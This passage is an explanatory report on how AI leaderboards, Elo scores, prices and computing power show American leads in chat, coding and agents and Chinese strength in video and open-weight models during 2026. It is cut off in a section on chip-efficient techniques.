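# Why China and the United States Lead in Different Areas of AI

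## What does it mean for a country to lead in AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do mental work, such as writing, programming, drawing or driving. Companies in the United States and China make most of the strongest systems. American developers lead in models that write, reason and code. China has the most developers of strong video generation models, and is also strong in robot hardware and in models that anyone can download. The usual explanations for this split are differences in computing power, ownership of data and video platforms, law, and manufacturing.

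An *area* of AI is a kind of output, such as text or video, or a use, such as coding or driverless cars, in which people can compare developers' work. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models available on a given date. The date matters because new models appear often. Arena, a website that ranks models by its users' votes, added new models to its rankings on at least twelve days of November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026).

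### How companies make and run models

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. In training, a developer repeatedly gives the model text, images or video, compares its output with a target, and adjusts the weights a little. A text model first learns to predict the next word. Further training then pushes it towards answers that people or automatic checks mark as good.

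After training, a model still uses processing power for every request. A ten-second video or a long chain of reasoning takes far more than a short answer, so the total grows with the number of users and with what they ask for.

*Compute* is the processing power used to train AI models, run the experiments that come before training, and serve users. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A chip that is serving users cannot run an experiment at the same time, so a company short of chips has to choose between the two.

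Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and adapt the models within the limits of their licences. These are called *open-weight* models. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a paid connection for other software. *China is running multiple AI races*, a 2026 commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institution, describes most of China's leading models as open and most of the top American models as closed.

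### Companies lead, and countries add them up

A country's lead in AI combines the results of its companies, and one or two of them can decide it. In June 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0 tied for first with 1211 points on the *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The best American model, Google's Veo 3.1, had 1094. Without ByteDance and Alibaba, the best Chinese model would have been Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 Omni at 1099, and China's lead would have fallen from 117 points to five, which is less than the nine-point margin of error on each score.

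People who say a country leads in AI may mean that one of its companies has the best model in a particular area. This is the kind of lead that makes headlines, and one new release can end it.

They may instead mean depth, the number of strong models a country's companies offer. A country can keep its depth when one company has a bad quarter, but depth is easy to miscount because a leaderboard may list several versions of the same model. Of the first fourteen entries on that June leaderboard, eight were Chinese and six were American, but four of the Chinese entries were versions of Kling 3.0 and three of the American entries were versions of Veo 3.1. The fourteen entries came from five Chinese companies and three American ones.

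A country can also lead in use or in revenue, and the leader in one may not lead in the other. Brookings reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in cumulative downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The Chinese companies earn nothing from the downloads themselves and hope to sell support and cloud services for the models, while owners of closed models charge for subscriptions or by the request.

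Finally, a country can lead by controlling inputs such as chips, machine parts and data. The United States uses *export controls*, rules that restrict the sale or transfer of goods and technology abroad, to limit China's access to Nvidia's advanced AI chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, by Brookings' count. China has the overlapping hardware industries and cheap mass production that robots need. Control of inputs usually changes more slowly than a ranking, but it is a less direct measure of results. Brookings notes that DeepSeek's V3.2 model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, although the Chinese company probably had far less computing power.

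### From votes to scores

For chat, images and video, the most quoted standings come from *preference boards*. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* confirms that only blind votes count towards the rankings. Artificial Analysis counts votes from screened evaluators and ignores the public's. Its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* requires evaluators to play each clip for at least eight seconds, and about one pairing in five is a hidden check with an agreed answer. The company discards all votes from any session that fails these checks.

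The votes then become an *Elo score*, a type of rating that comes from chess. Only the gap between two scores has a meaning. If one model stands *d* points above another, the chance that a voter prefers it is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With no gap, P is 50%. With a gap of 400 points it is 91%, or ten wins for each loss.

Most real gaps are much smaller. For the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's digest of Arena's boards, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the general board with 1527 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the highest Chinese model with 1488. The 39-point gap gives P = 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%. The lead is larger than the margins of error, but voters prefer the Chinese model about 44 times in 100. In the June video ranking, Seedance 2.0 led Veo 3.1 by 117 points, which gives P of about 66%, so roughly two voters in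 three chose the Chinese video.

Both calculations assume a scale of 400 points, which not every board uses. The assumption is sound for Arena. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (Zhu, 2024) reproduces Arena's early scoring code with the scale set at 400, and a copy of the code on Hugging Face shows the base set at 10, as in the formula. Arena later wrote only that it multiplies its fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1000, which would turn 39 points into a 52% win rate if the coefficients used natural logarithms. Artificial Analysis reports its results "on an Elo scale" without stating the factor, so the 66% assumes the usual 400. The formula doesn't apply to Arena's ranking of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Arena bases that ranking on signals such as whether users mark a task as done and whether the agent acts on corrections, and gives the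 result as a percentage improvement over an average model.

The method of fitting scores to votes matters too. Arena began with Elo, the classic chess procedure, which adjusts both players' scores a little after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who can improve with practice, but a released model mostly stays the same, and the scores jumped around with the order of the votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that started the site, announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the scores that make all the votes together most probable. It counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that supports the change. Elo rankings depended heavily on the user's settings, and Bradley-Terry has no such settings.

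Every score has a confidence interval, a range that probably holds the true value and narrows as votes come in. Arena uses these ranges to work out the best and worst rank each model could hold, and treats two models as tied if their possible ranks overlap. On the web-development board in late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1822 and its Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1820, with margins of error of 15 and 11 points, so the two were tied.

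### Lag in months

Analysts also express a lead as *lag in months*, the time between a leading model reaching a score and a follower reaching the same score.

Suppose an American model answers 50 of the 100 questions on a test correctly in January, and a newer one answers 60 in April. A Chinese model reaches 50 in May, so it lags by four months at that score and trails the best American model by ten questions. In June another Chinese model reaches 60, two months after the American one did, but by then the best American model answers 75. The lag has halved while the gap has grown to fifteen questions. Both figures are correct, so a writer could cite the lag to argue that China is catching up or the gap to argue that it is falling behind.

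The full length of a lag is unknown until the follower reaches the same level. As of June, the follower has not yet reached 75 questions, so the lag at that level is still open. Lags are also measured from public releases. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model joins the rankings only if the public can use it, or soon will, and it has at least about 1,000 votes. A company that keeps its best model in-house for half a year therefore looks half a year less advanced than it is.

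### What each measure misses

Voters on Arena's web-development board judge the application they can see, and few will read its code. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, models do well on the board by producing appealing applications that work as the user intended. Developers can train models to appeal to voters. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that was customised "to optimize for human preference", according to a statement from Arena quoted by Willison (2025), and Arena tightened its rules afterwards. Arena also corrects for some of the effects of style, and in July 2026 it launched a ranking that adds factual accuracy to the votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) also records a bias towards the answer on the left in a batch of votes from a new format, and the site adjusted the scores for it.

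Easy questions hide differences between models, because when both answer well, the vote comes down to taste and splits about evenly. Suppose that 80% of prompts are like this, and that voters prefer the stronger model 80% of the time on the rest. Its overall win rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 40 points. On the hard prompts alone, the gap would be about 240 points. Arena has a separate ranking for expert-level prompts, which are 5.5% of the total, and reports sharper separations between models there. Artificial Analysis retires video prompts once they no longer separate the models. A small gap on a general leaderboard may therefore mean that the models are close or that most voters aren't asking anything difficult.

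A developer can also choose which version's score to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, found that some companies tested undisclosed versions on Arena in private and published only selected scores. This can inflate a score by chance, because among ten equally good versions, the one with the luckiest votes looks better than it is. Cohere and Arena both have a commercial interest in the matter, since Cohere sells its own models and Arena sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks. Arena's rules of April 2026 still allow a developer to test several unreleased versions, but they now mark the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until it has received enough new votes after release.

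Scores from different dates may not be comparable. Artificial Analysis gave Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) 1093 points in June 2026. By December it had changed its prompts and list of competitors and set its scale by fixing Kling's score at 1000, so the score was lower although the model had not become worse. Arena changed the definitions of two of its agent signals in the autumn, and on 18 November it tied the agent scores to a set of established models so that a score would no longer fall just because the average had risen.

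Leaderboards can also rank the same model differently. In late 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 10 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, an Elo ranking for office work. With a gap that small, the two models would win almost equally often in direct comparisons. On Arena's agent leaderboard in the last week of November, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 24th, with a net improvement of 3.92% compared with the leader's 27.44%.

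Counts have simpler faults. A download may lead to a product with a million users or to a file that nobody opens. Shipments, the common measure for robots and drones, ignore skill, so a humanoid robot that dances at a trade fair counts the same as one that sorts parts for a whole shift. Spending on data centres shows how much a country has invested but doesn't measure the results.

### One race or several

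Which of these measures deserve attention depends on how one understands the competition. Under the *single-race view*, AI competition has one finish line and one winner. People who hold this view usually place the finish line at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. If they are right, the best general model and the compute behind it matter most, and a lead in video or drones matters only as far as it helps a country reach AGI first.

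In the *several-contests view*, countries compete in distinct areas, each with its own inputs, measures and stakes, so a country can win in some and lose in others. Brookings, for example, describes China as competing on efficiency, adoption and physical products while American companies spend heavily in pursuit of AGI.

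## Who leads in language, code, images and video?

American companies lead in chat, coding, agent work and image generation, by widely varying margins. In video, American and Chinese models alternated in first place during 2026, and by the autumn the two main preference leaderboards differed on which was first.

The table shows the leading model and the best Chinese model on three of Arena's boards for the week of 23 to 29 November 2026. The rankings come from IT之家's digest, and the percentages in the last column come from the Elo formula.

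| Area | Leader | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 1527 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot), 22nd, 1488 | 39 points: voters prefer the leader 56% of the time |
| Front-end coding | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 1822 | Qwen4 Max (Alibaba), 9th, 1752 | 70 points: voters prefer the leader 60% of the time |
| Agents | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 27.44% | Qwen4 Max (Alibaba), 18th, 7.30% | 20 percentage points |

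### Chat

All ten of the highest-ranked chat models were American. Six came from Anthropic, three from Google and one from Meta. OpenAI had none.

Kimi K3 is closer to the top ten than its rank suggests. It trails Claude Opus 4.7, in tenth place, by only 13 points, although there are eleven models between them. With that gap, voters would prefer the Claude model about 52 times in 100. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max (1484) and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro (1483) are level with Kimi K3 within the margins of error.

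The gap narrowed over the summer and widened in the autumn. IT之家 reported that the best Chinese model was 17th and 30 points behind the leader in the week of 6 to 12 July, and that Kimi K3 entered the top ten a week later. In the first week of September, Kimi K3 was 12th and 18 points behind. By mid-November the gap had grown to 39 points, although Kimi K3's score had only slipped from 1489 to 1487. Google had released its Gemini 4 models in the meantime, and no Chinese company had released a chat model that voters preferred to Kimi K3.

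### Code

Arena's front-end board ranks models on building web pages and small applications. In late November Anthropic held the first three places, Google and OpenAI held the next five, and Qwen4 Max was ninth. Qwen4 Max's score had a margin of error of 16 points, and its range overlapped with those of the models in third to eighth place, so only Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were clearly ahead of it.

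A Chinese model, Kimi K3, took first place on this board in the week of 13 to 19 July. Claude Opus 5 had passed it by the end of August, and then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 entered above both. In the first week of September, IT之家 listed an updated Qwen 3.8 Max as the best Chinese model, in fourth place and 111 points behind GPT-6 Astra. By mid-November the best Chinese model was 151 points behind, by IT之家's figures. Qwen4 Max joined the board the following week and cut the gap by more than half. Kimi K3 ended November in 23rd place.

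China also has some depth here. In late November, eight of the top thirty models came from five Chinese companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi.

### Why the gap is so much larger for agents

Arena scores agents on signals from real sessions instead of paired votes. It gives each session to a randomly chosen model and doesn't tell the user which one. Arena's guide to the board, updated on 18 November, lists four signals: task completion, the handling of corrections, whether users praise or complain, and how quickly the model recovers after causing a command to fail. The headline score is the plain average of the four.

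Part of the 20-point gap comes from Anthropic's lead over every other company. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 19.12%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon was third with 18.29%, 11 points ahead of Qwen4 Max. The next Chinese model was Tencent's Hy4 at 6.09%.

The chat and agent scores are in different units, so 39 and 20 can't be compared directly. Even so, a 39-point Elo gap reflects a slight preference, while the agent gap reflects a large difference in how the work turned out. This is probably in large part because agent tasks take many steps. In one week of sessions, Arena counted an average of about 16.5 tool calls per session, such as running a command, writing a file or searching the web. If one model gets 99% of its steps right and another gets 97%, few users would notice the difference on a single step. Over sixteen steps, the 99% model finishes without a mistake 85% of the time and the 97%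 model only 61%. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so the true effect is smaller but in the same direction.

Long sessions also require a model to keep track of far more material. About 32% of Arena's recent sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input, and 8% with at least a million. A short chat question tests none of this, and as noted earlier, easy questions pull the results of chat votes towards an even split.

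The vote-based boards show the same pattern. In the first week of September, Kimi K3 was 18 points behind the leader in general chat and 10 points behind on coding questions in chat, so the leader's expected share of votes against it was 53% and 51%. On the front-end board, where the model has to produce something that works, Kimi K3 was 123 points behind, and the leader's expected share was 67%.

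The agent score exaggerates the gap a little because it includes users' reactions as well as results. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 68.66% on the measure comparing praise with complaints, with a margin of error of 12 points. That measure makes up a quarter of the average, so it contributes about 17 of the model's 27 points. On task completion alone, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 22.91% and Qwen4 Max scored 8.87%, a gap of 14 points.

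The gap has probably grown during 2026. On Arena's first agent board, from June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 10.7%, and the best Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM 5.1, had 3.4%, ahead of every Google model. The growth from 7 points to 20 is only a rough guide because Arena then used five signals and a different set of models for its average.

### Prices

Developers charge customers per million tokens sent (input) and received (output). The table lists prices from IT之家's late-November digest beside the front-end scores.

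| Model | Front-end score | Input price | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1822 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1820 | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1765 | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1755 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 1752 | $1.50 | $4.50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 1683 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1659 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
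| MiMo V2.6 Flash (Xiaomi) | 1637 | $0.14 | $0.28 |

Chinese models have a large price advantage at the bottom of the range and little or none at the top. DeepSeek's output price is one sixty-seventh of what Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, yet the Elo formula implies that voters would still choose DeepSeek's application 28% of the time. Qwen4 Max scores about the same as GPT-6.2 Sol and costs less than half as much for output. But Moonshot charges the same as OpenAI for a model that scores 72 points lower.

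In mid-November, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked ninth in chat with 1497 points and cost $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output. All four Chinese models in IT之家's chat table for that week scored lower and cost more.

Token prices are also an imperfect guide to the cost of a finished task. Arena found that some agents with low list prices were expensive in practice because they took more steps or needed more turns from the user. Willison described an Artificial Analysis chart from the summer of 2026 in which DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about $0.03 per task and every model that scored higher cost between $0.40 and $3. Two of those more expensive models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, were Chinese, so the very low prices are better evidence about DeepSeek than about Chinese models in general.

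### Images

ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's text-to-image board in the last week of November in 11th place, with 1296 points, making it the highest-ranked Chinese model. Google ranks high even with cheap models. Its Nano Banana 2 Lite, which costs 3.4 cents per image, was fifth on the board around its launch in the summer, according to *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*.

### Video during 2026

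American companies led in video at the end of 2025. On 10 December, Google held the first three places and OpenAI the fourth in *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025), a ranking by LMArena (now Arena). The best Chinese company, Alibaba, was seventh and 92 points behind. Runway, also American, led Artificial Analysis's leaderboard that month with Gen-4.5, according to *Best Video Generation AI Models in 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Pinggy. In January 2026, xAI released Grok Imagine 1.0 at $4.20 per minute of video, compared with $30 for OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*.

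Kuaishou launched its video model Kling 3.0 on 4 February, and ByteDance launched its own, Seedance 2.0, on 12 February. On 6 March, Arena (2026) still ranked Google in the first three places, and ByteDance's best entry was 13th. By 12 May, ByteDance was first with 1457 points, Alibaba second with 1435 and Google third with 1372.

Alibaba's second-place model was HappyHorse, which appeared anonymously on Artificial Analysis in April and reached first place before Alibaba claimed it, according to The Next Web's *China quietly won AI video*. In mid-June, HappyHorse led Seedance 2.0 by 84 points on Artificial Analysis's board for silent clips and tied with it on the board for clips with sound.

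Google announced Gemini Omni Flash in May. By 10 June the model led Arena's leaderboard with 1527 points to Seedance 2.0's 1466, according to Agentpedia, a developer site. Arena marked the score as preliminary because it was based on 2,649 votes, compared with more than 34,000 for Seedance. Google's lead lasted through the summer. In early September two Google models held the top places on the board, one of them with 1511 points from almost 22,000 votes.

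OpenAI left the video generation market during the same months, closing the Sora app on 26 April and the paid API for developers on 24 September, according to Pinggy.

Three strong Chinese models then came out within a week. ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, the Shanghai company MiniMax announced H3 on the same day, and Alibaba opened a test version of Wan 3.0 on 6 August. In August, The Next Web reported that Gemini Omni Flash ranked first on Artificial Analysis and that Chinese models held the next nine places. Alibaba had four of the nine, Kuaishou had two, and MiniMax, ByteDance and Skywork had one each.

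In the autumn, first place varied by leaderboard. The table lists the leader on each one and the best model from the other country.

| Date (2026) | Board | Leader | Best from the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Arena, text to video | Google, 1515 | Alibaba, 3rd, 1494 |
| 12 October | Artificial Analysis, text to video with sound | Wan 3.0 (Alibaba), 1156 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 (Google), 7th to 8th, 1113 |
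| 26 October | Artificial Analysis, image to video with sound | MiniMax H3, 1140 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 (Google), 4th, 1132 |
| November | Arena, text to video | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google), on 5 November | Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance), 6th, in the week of 9 to 15 November |

The October text-to-video scores come from Pinggy. The image-to-video scores come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which ranks models on turning a still picture into a clip. Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November with clips of up to 15 seconds and a 30% price cut (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Wei Linhua reported on the Chinese site DoNews on 15 November that the model went straight to first place on both of Arena's video boards. In IT之家's ranking for that week, Seedance 2.0 was sixth, Seedance 2.5 seventh and Wan 3.0 eighth.

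### Why the two video boards disagree

Wan 3.0 was first on one board in October and eighth on the other a month later. New releases explain some of the difference, since Google released a model on 5 November, after Pinggy recorded the October ranking. The boards also differed in June, when Arena already listed Gemini Omni Flash and Artificial Analysis did not.

The tests differ too. Arena's ranking depends on what its visitors type and which clip they prefer. Artificial Analysis writes its own prompts, 1,000 of them for text to video with sound, spread evenly across ten kinds of use, such as advertising and animation, and ten abilities, such as physics and lip movement. The prompts are meant to be difficult, with several interacting subjects or large movements, and evaluators are asked to wear headphones. Every clip is ten seconds long, so the ability of Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 to produce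 thirty seconds in one pass doesn't help them in this ranking.

The gaps between the leading models are small enough for minor differences in method to reverse their order. Google led Alibaba by 21 points on Arena in September, which means it won about 53% of votes. Alibaba led Google by 43 points on Artificial Analysis in October, or about 56% of votes on the usual 400-point scale. On the image-to-video board, only 19 points separated the first seven models, and any of them could have ranked almost anywhere in that group. Their prices varied far more than their scores. A minute of video cost $2.55 from FLUX 3 Max, made by the German company Black Forest Labs, $4.80 from MiniMax H3, $9.12 from Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 and $34.12 from Seedance 2.5.

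An overall score also hides differences between tasks. Wei gave the same prompts to four Chinese models and compared the clips. Seedance 2.5 did best at acting, dancing and changing light. Wan 3.0 was best at copying objects from reference pictures, but when asked to show a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with swinging steel balls, it made the balls fly about. Kling 4.0 handled the cradle best. One writer's judgement of a handful of clips is weak evidence of which model is better overall, but it shows why a film-maker and an advertiser might choose different models.

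### The best model and the deepest field

Google has had the best video model for much of 2026, at least on Arena. The case for Chinese leadership rests on the number of Chinese companies with strong models, and it is much stronger on Artificial Analysis than on Arena. The August top ten on Artificial Analysis had models from five Chinese companies and one American company. Arena's top ten in early September had five models from three Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance and MiniMax), along with models from three American companies (Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI). SpaceXAI's model scored 1491 points, three fewer than Alibaba's best, so the United States would have been close to the top there even without Google.

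China has more companies just below the top. In October, Kuaishou, PixVerse and Shengshu, the maker of Vidu, had models between 14th and 20th place on the image-to-video board. The only identified American model in that range was Google's Veo 3.1 Fast. Several of these Chinese companies also have the money to continue. Wei reports that Kling raised 19.8 billion yuan from outside investors in November at a valuation of about $18 billion, and that Shengshu raised $500 million earlier in the year.

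### Open-weight models

Chinese developers lead in open-weight language and video models, which anyone can download. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, scored 3.4% on Arena's agent board in June, the highest of any Chinese model. The only American open-weight model on that board, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored −14.6%, below all six Chinese models. Google keeps its stronger Gemini models closed, so the gap partly reflects which models it chooses to release.

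In video, MiniMax H3 is far ahead of other open-weight models. On 25 November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* gave it 1159 points and gave LTX-2.5 Fast, from the Israeli company Lightricks, 939. Voters would prefer H3 to LTX-2.5 Fast in about 78 of 100 comparisons. Other companies have begun to build on H3, a sign of influence that Brookings' download counts don't measure. Pinggy describes Utopai X, second on Artificial Analysis in October, as a derivative of H3. The American company Pika has an open-weight model called H3 Flex, which had 1124 points and, judging by its name, is also derived from H3.

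According to Pinggy, MiniMax's standard licence for H3 excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and requires companies elsewhere with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to get written permission. Alibaba has become less open with its own video models. It published the weights of Wan 2.2 but offers Wan 2.7 and Wan 3.0 only through its servers.

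## How far does computing power explain the American lead in language and code?

Computing power explains much of the American lead in coding and agents, but less of the lead in chat. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, yet voters prefer the best American chat model to the best Chinese one only 56% of the time. Chinese developers make up for part of the shortage with efficient designs and by training on American models' answers. American companies also earn about ten times as much from AI as Chinese companies, and they use the money to buy more chips.

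### Where the compute goes

*Pretraining*, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next word, uses the first share of the computing power. It takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use. DeepSeek's V3, from the end of 2024, uses about 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Developers judge the result by the *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

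*Reinforcement learning* follows. The model attempts a problem such as fixing a faulty program, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This uses a lot of compute because the model has to write out every attempt, including failures.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, uses OpenAI's models to show how much this stage can add. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, and o3's was only slightly lower. Yet the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, according to an account of the article by the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than all of them but scored only 137.

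Developers also need compute for experiments. Researchers test ideas about data, model design and training methods on smaller models before committing to a large run, and many of the ideas fail. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work.

Finally, serving users takes compute for as long as the model is on sale. Agents need the most, because each tool call adds to the session's record and the model works from the whole record at the next step. A company without enough chips for such sessions has to limit its users, shorten the model's reasoning or take chips away from research.

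### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An older Epoch AI estimate, for large chip clusters in May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. The two estimates count different things, so the lower figure for China doesn't show that its share fell.

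Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip from 2022. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly two million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million, so China would hold about 12%, including smuggled chips.

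Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI also finds that much of the world's AI compute doesn't go to the leading laboratories, so a country's share is only a rough guide to what any one laboratory can use. But the leading laboratories' share is growing fast. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

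The gap in investment is similar. In *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026), Rhodium Group expects China to invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, double the 2025 amount. The report estimates American data centre investment at about $800 billion, according to a Chinese summary, 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). China is therefore investing about 17 cents for every American dollar. Four American companies have announced $650 billion for 2026, more than four times the Chinese total.

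Chinese companies also have trouble getting chips even when they have the money. American rules limit what they can buy from Nvidia, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### What one training run takes

Anthropic's figures suggest that the size of the final training run does not decide which model is best, and so that these gaps do not explain the American lead on their own. Kaplan wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, cites a clarification by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

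An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. If a large run achieves 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14, then 10^26 operations take roughly 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. On the assumptions above, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 36 days at Horinger and two and a half at Colossus 2. Horinger would probably take longer in practice, since Huawei's chips have less mature software and the site is also used for other work. Even so, one Chinese data centre could complete a run of this size within a few months.

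The same run would cost about $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That is 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. Ten such runs would have used about a seventh of that spending, so most of the money must have gone to serving customers, experiments and other work.

Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, so the strongest may be exceptions. The forum user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. If Fable 5 took three times as much, Horinger would need more than a hundred days to match it with the same methods.

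### Better algorithms also need compute

Kaplan argued that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and in the same article called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because laboratories use compute to find better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentioned experiments, synthetic data (training material that models write) and reinforcement learning as the main uses of compute. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) noted that Anthropic hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't check how much each method contributed.

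*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a laboratory with one-seventh of a rival's training compute could match the rival's model about 13 months later through better algorithms alone.

Tadepalli uses a simple formula, taken from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for the speed of this progress:

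software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a Chinese laboratory had as much research labour as an American one but a seventh of the compute, it would progress at (1/7)^0.45, or about 42%, of the American speed. In a year it would make five months' worth of American progress and fall seven months further behind.

The 2026 rankings don't show the gap growing nearly that fast. Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's web-development board for a week in July, and the gap in chat narrowed over the summer before it widened again. The formula may give compute too much weight, or the best Chinese laboratories may have more than a seventh of the compute of their American rivals. Chinese laboratories also don't have to discover everything themselves, because they can read published research, study each other's open-weight models and collect answers from American models.

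Tadepalli used the formula to reassess an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, which had attributed 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to help from AI. Tadepalli argued that Anthropic would have added research compute to keep up with its more productive researchers, and that counting this compute lowers AI's share to less than half. If so, a Chinese laboratory that gave its researchers equally good AI tools would gain less from them if it could not also add chips.

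Some algorithms also work well only at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A laboratory with only enough compute for the small test might drop the idea, while one with more compute would discover its value. Part of what looks like an American lead in algorithms may therefore come from having more compute.

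But compute alone doesn't make a company a leader. Meta is among the five largest owners of AI compute but had only one model in Arena's chat top ten in late November, while Anthropic, which isn't among the five, had six. Google also owns far more chips than Anthropic but trailed it by nine percentage points on the agent leaderboard.

### How Chinese developers stretch scarce chips

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the chip shortage to the growth of open-weight models that need less compute. Chinese developers rely on three main techniques, each saving a different resource.

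A *mixture-of-experts* model divides much of its network into many small parts and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion for each token, so it does roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic that a model using all its weights would need. All the weights still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different parts. American labs know the technique too, since Google researchers published an influential version in 2017.

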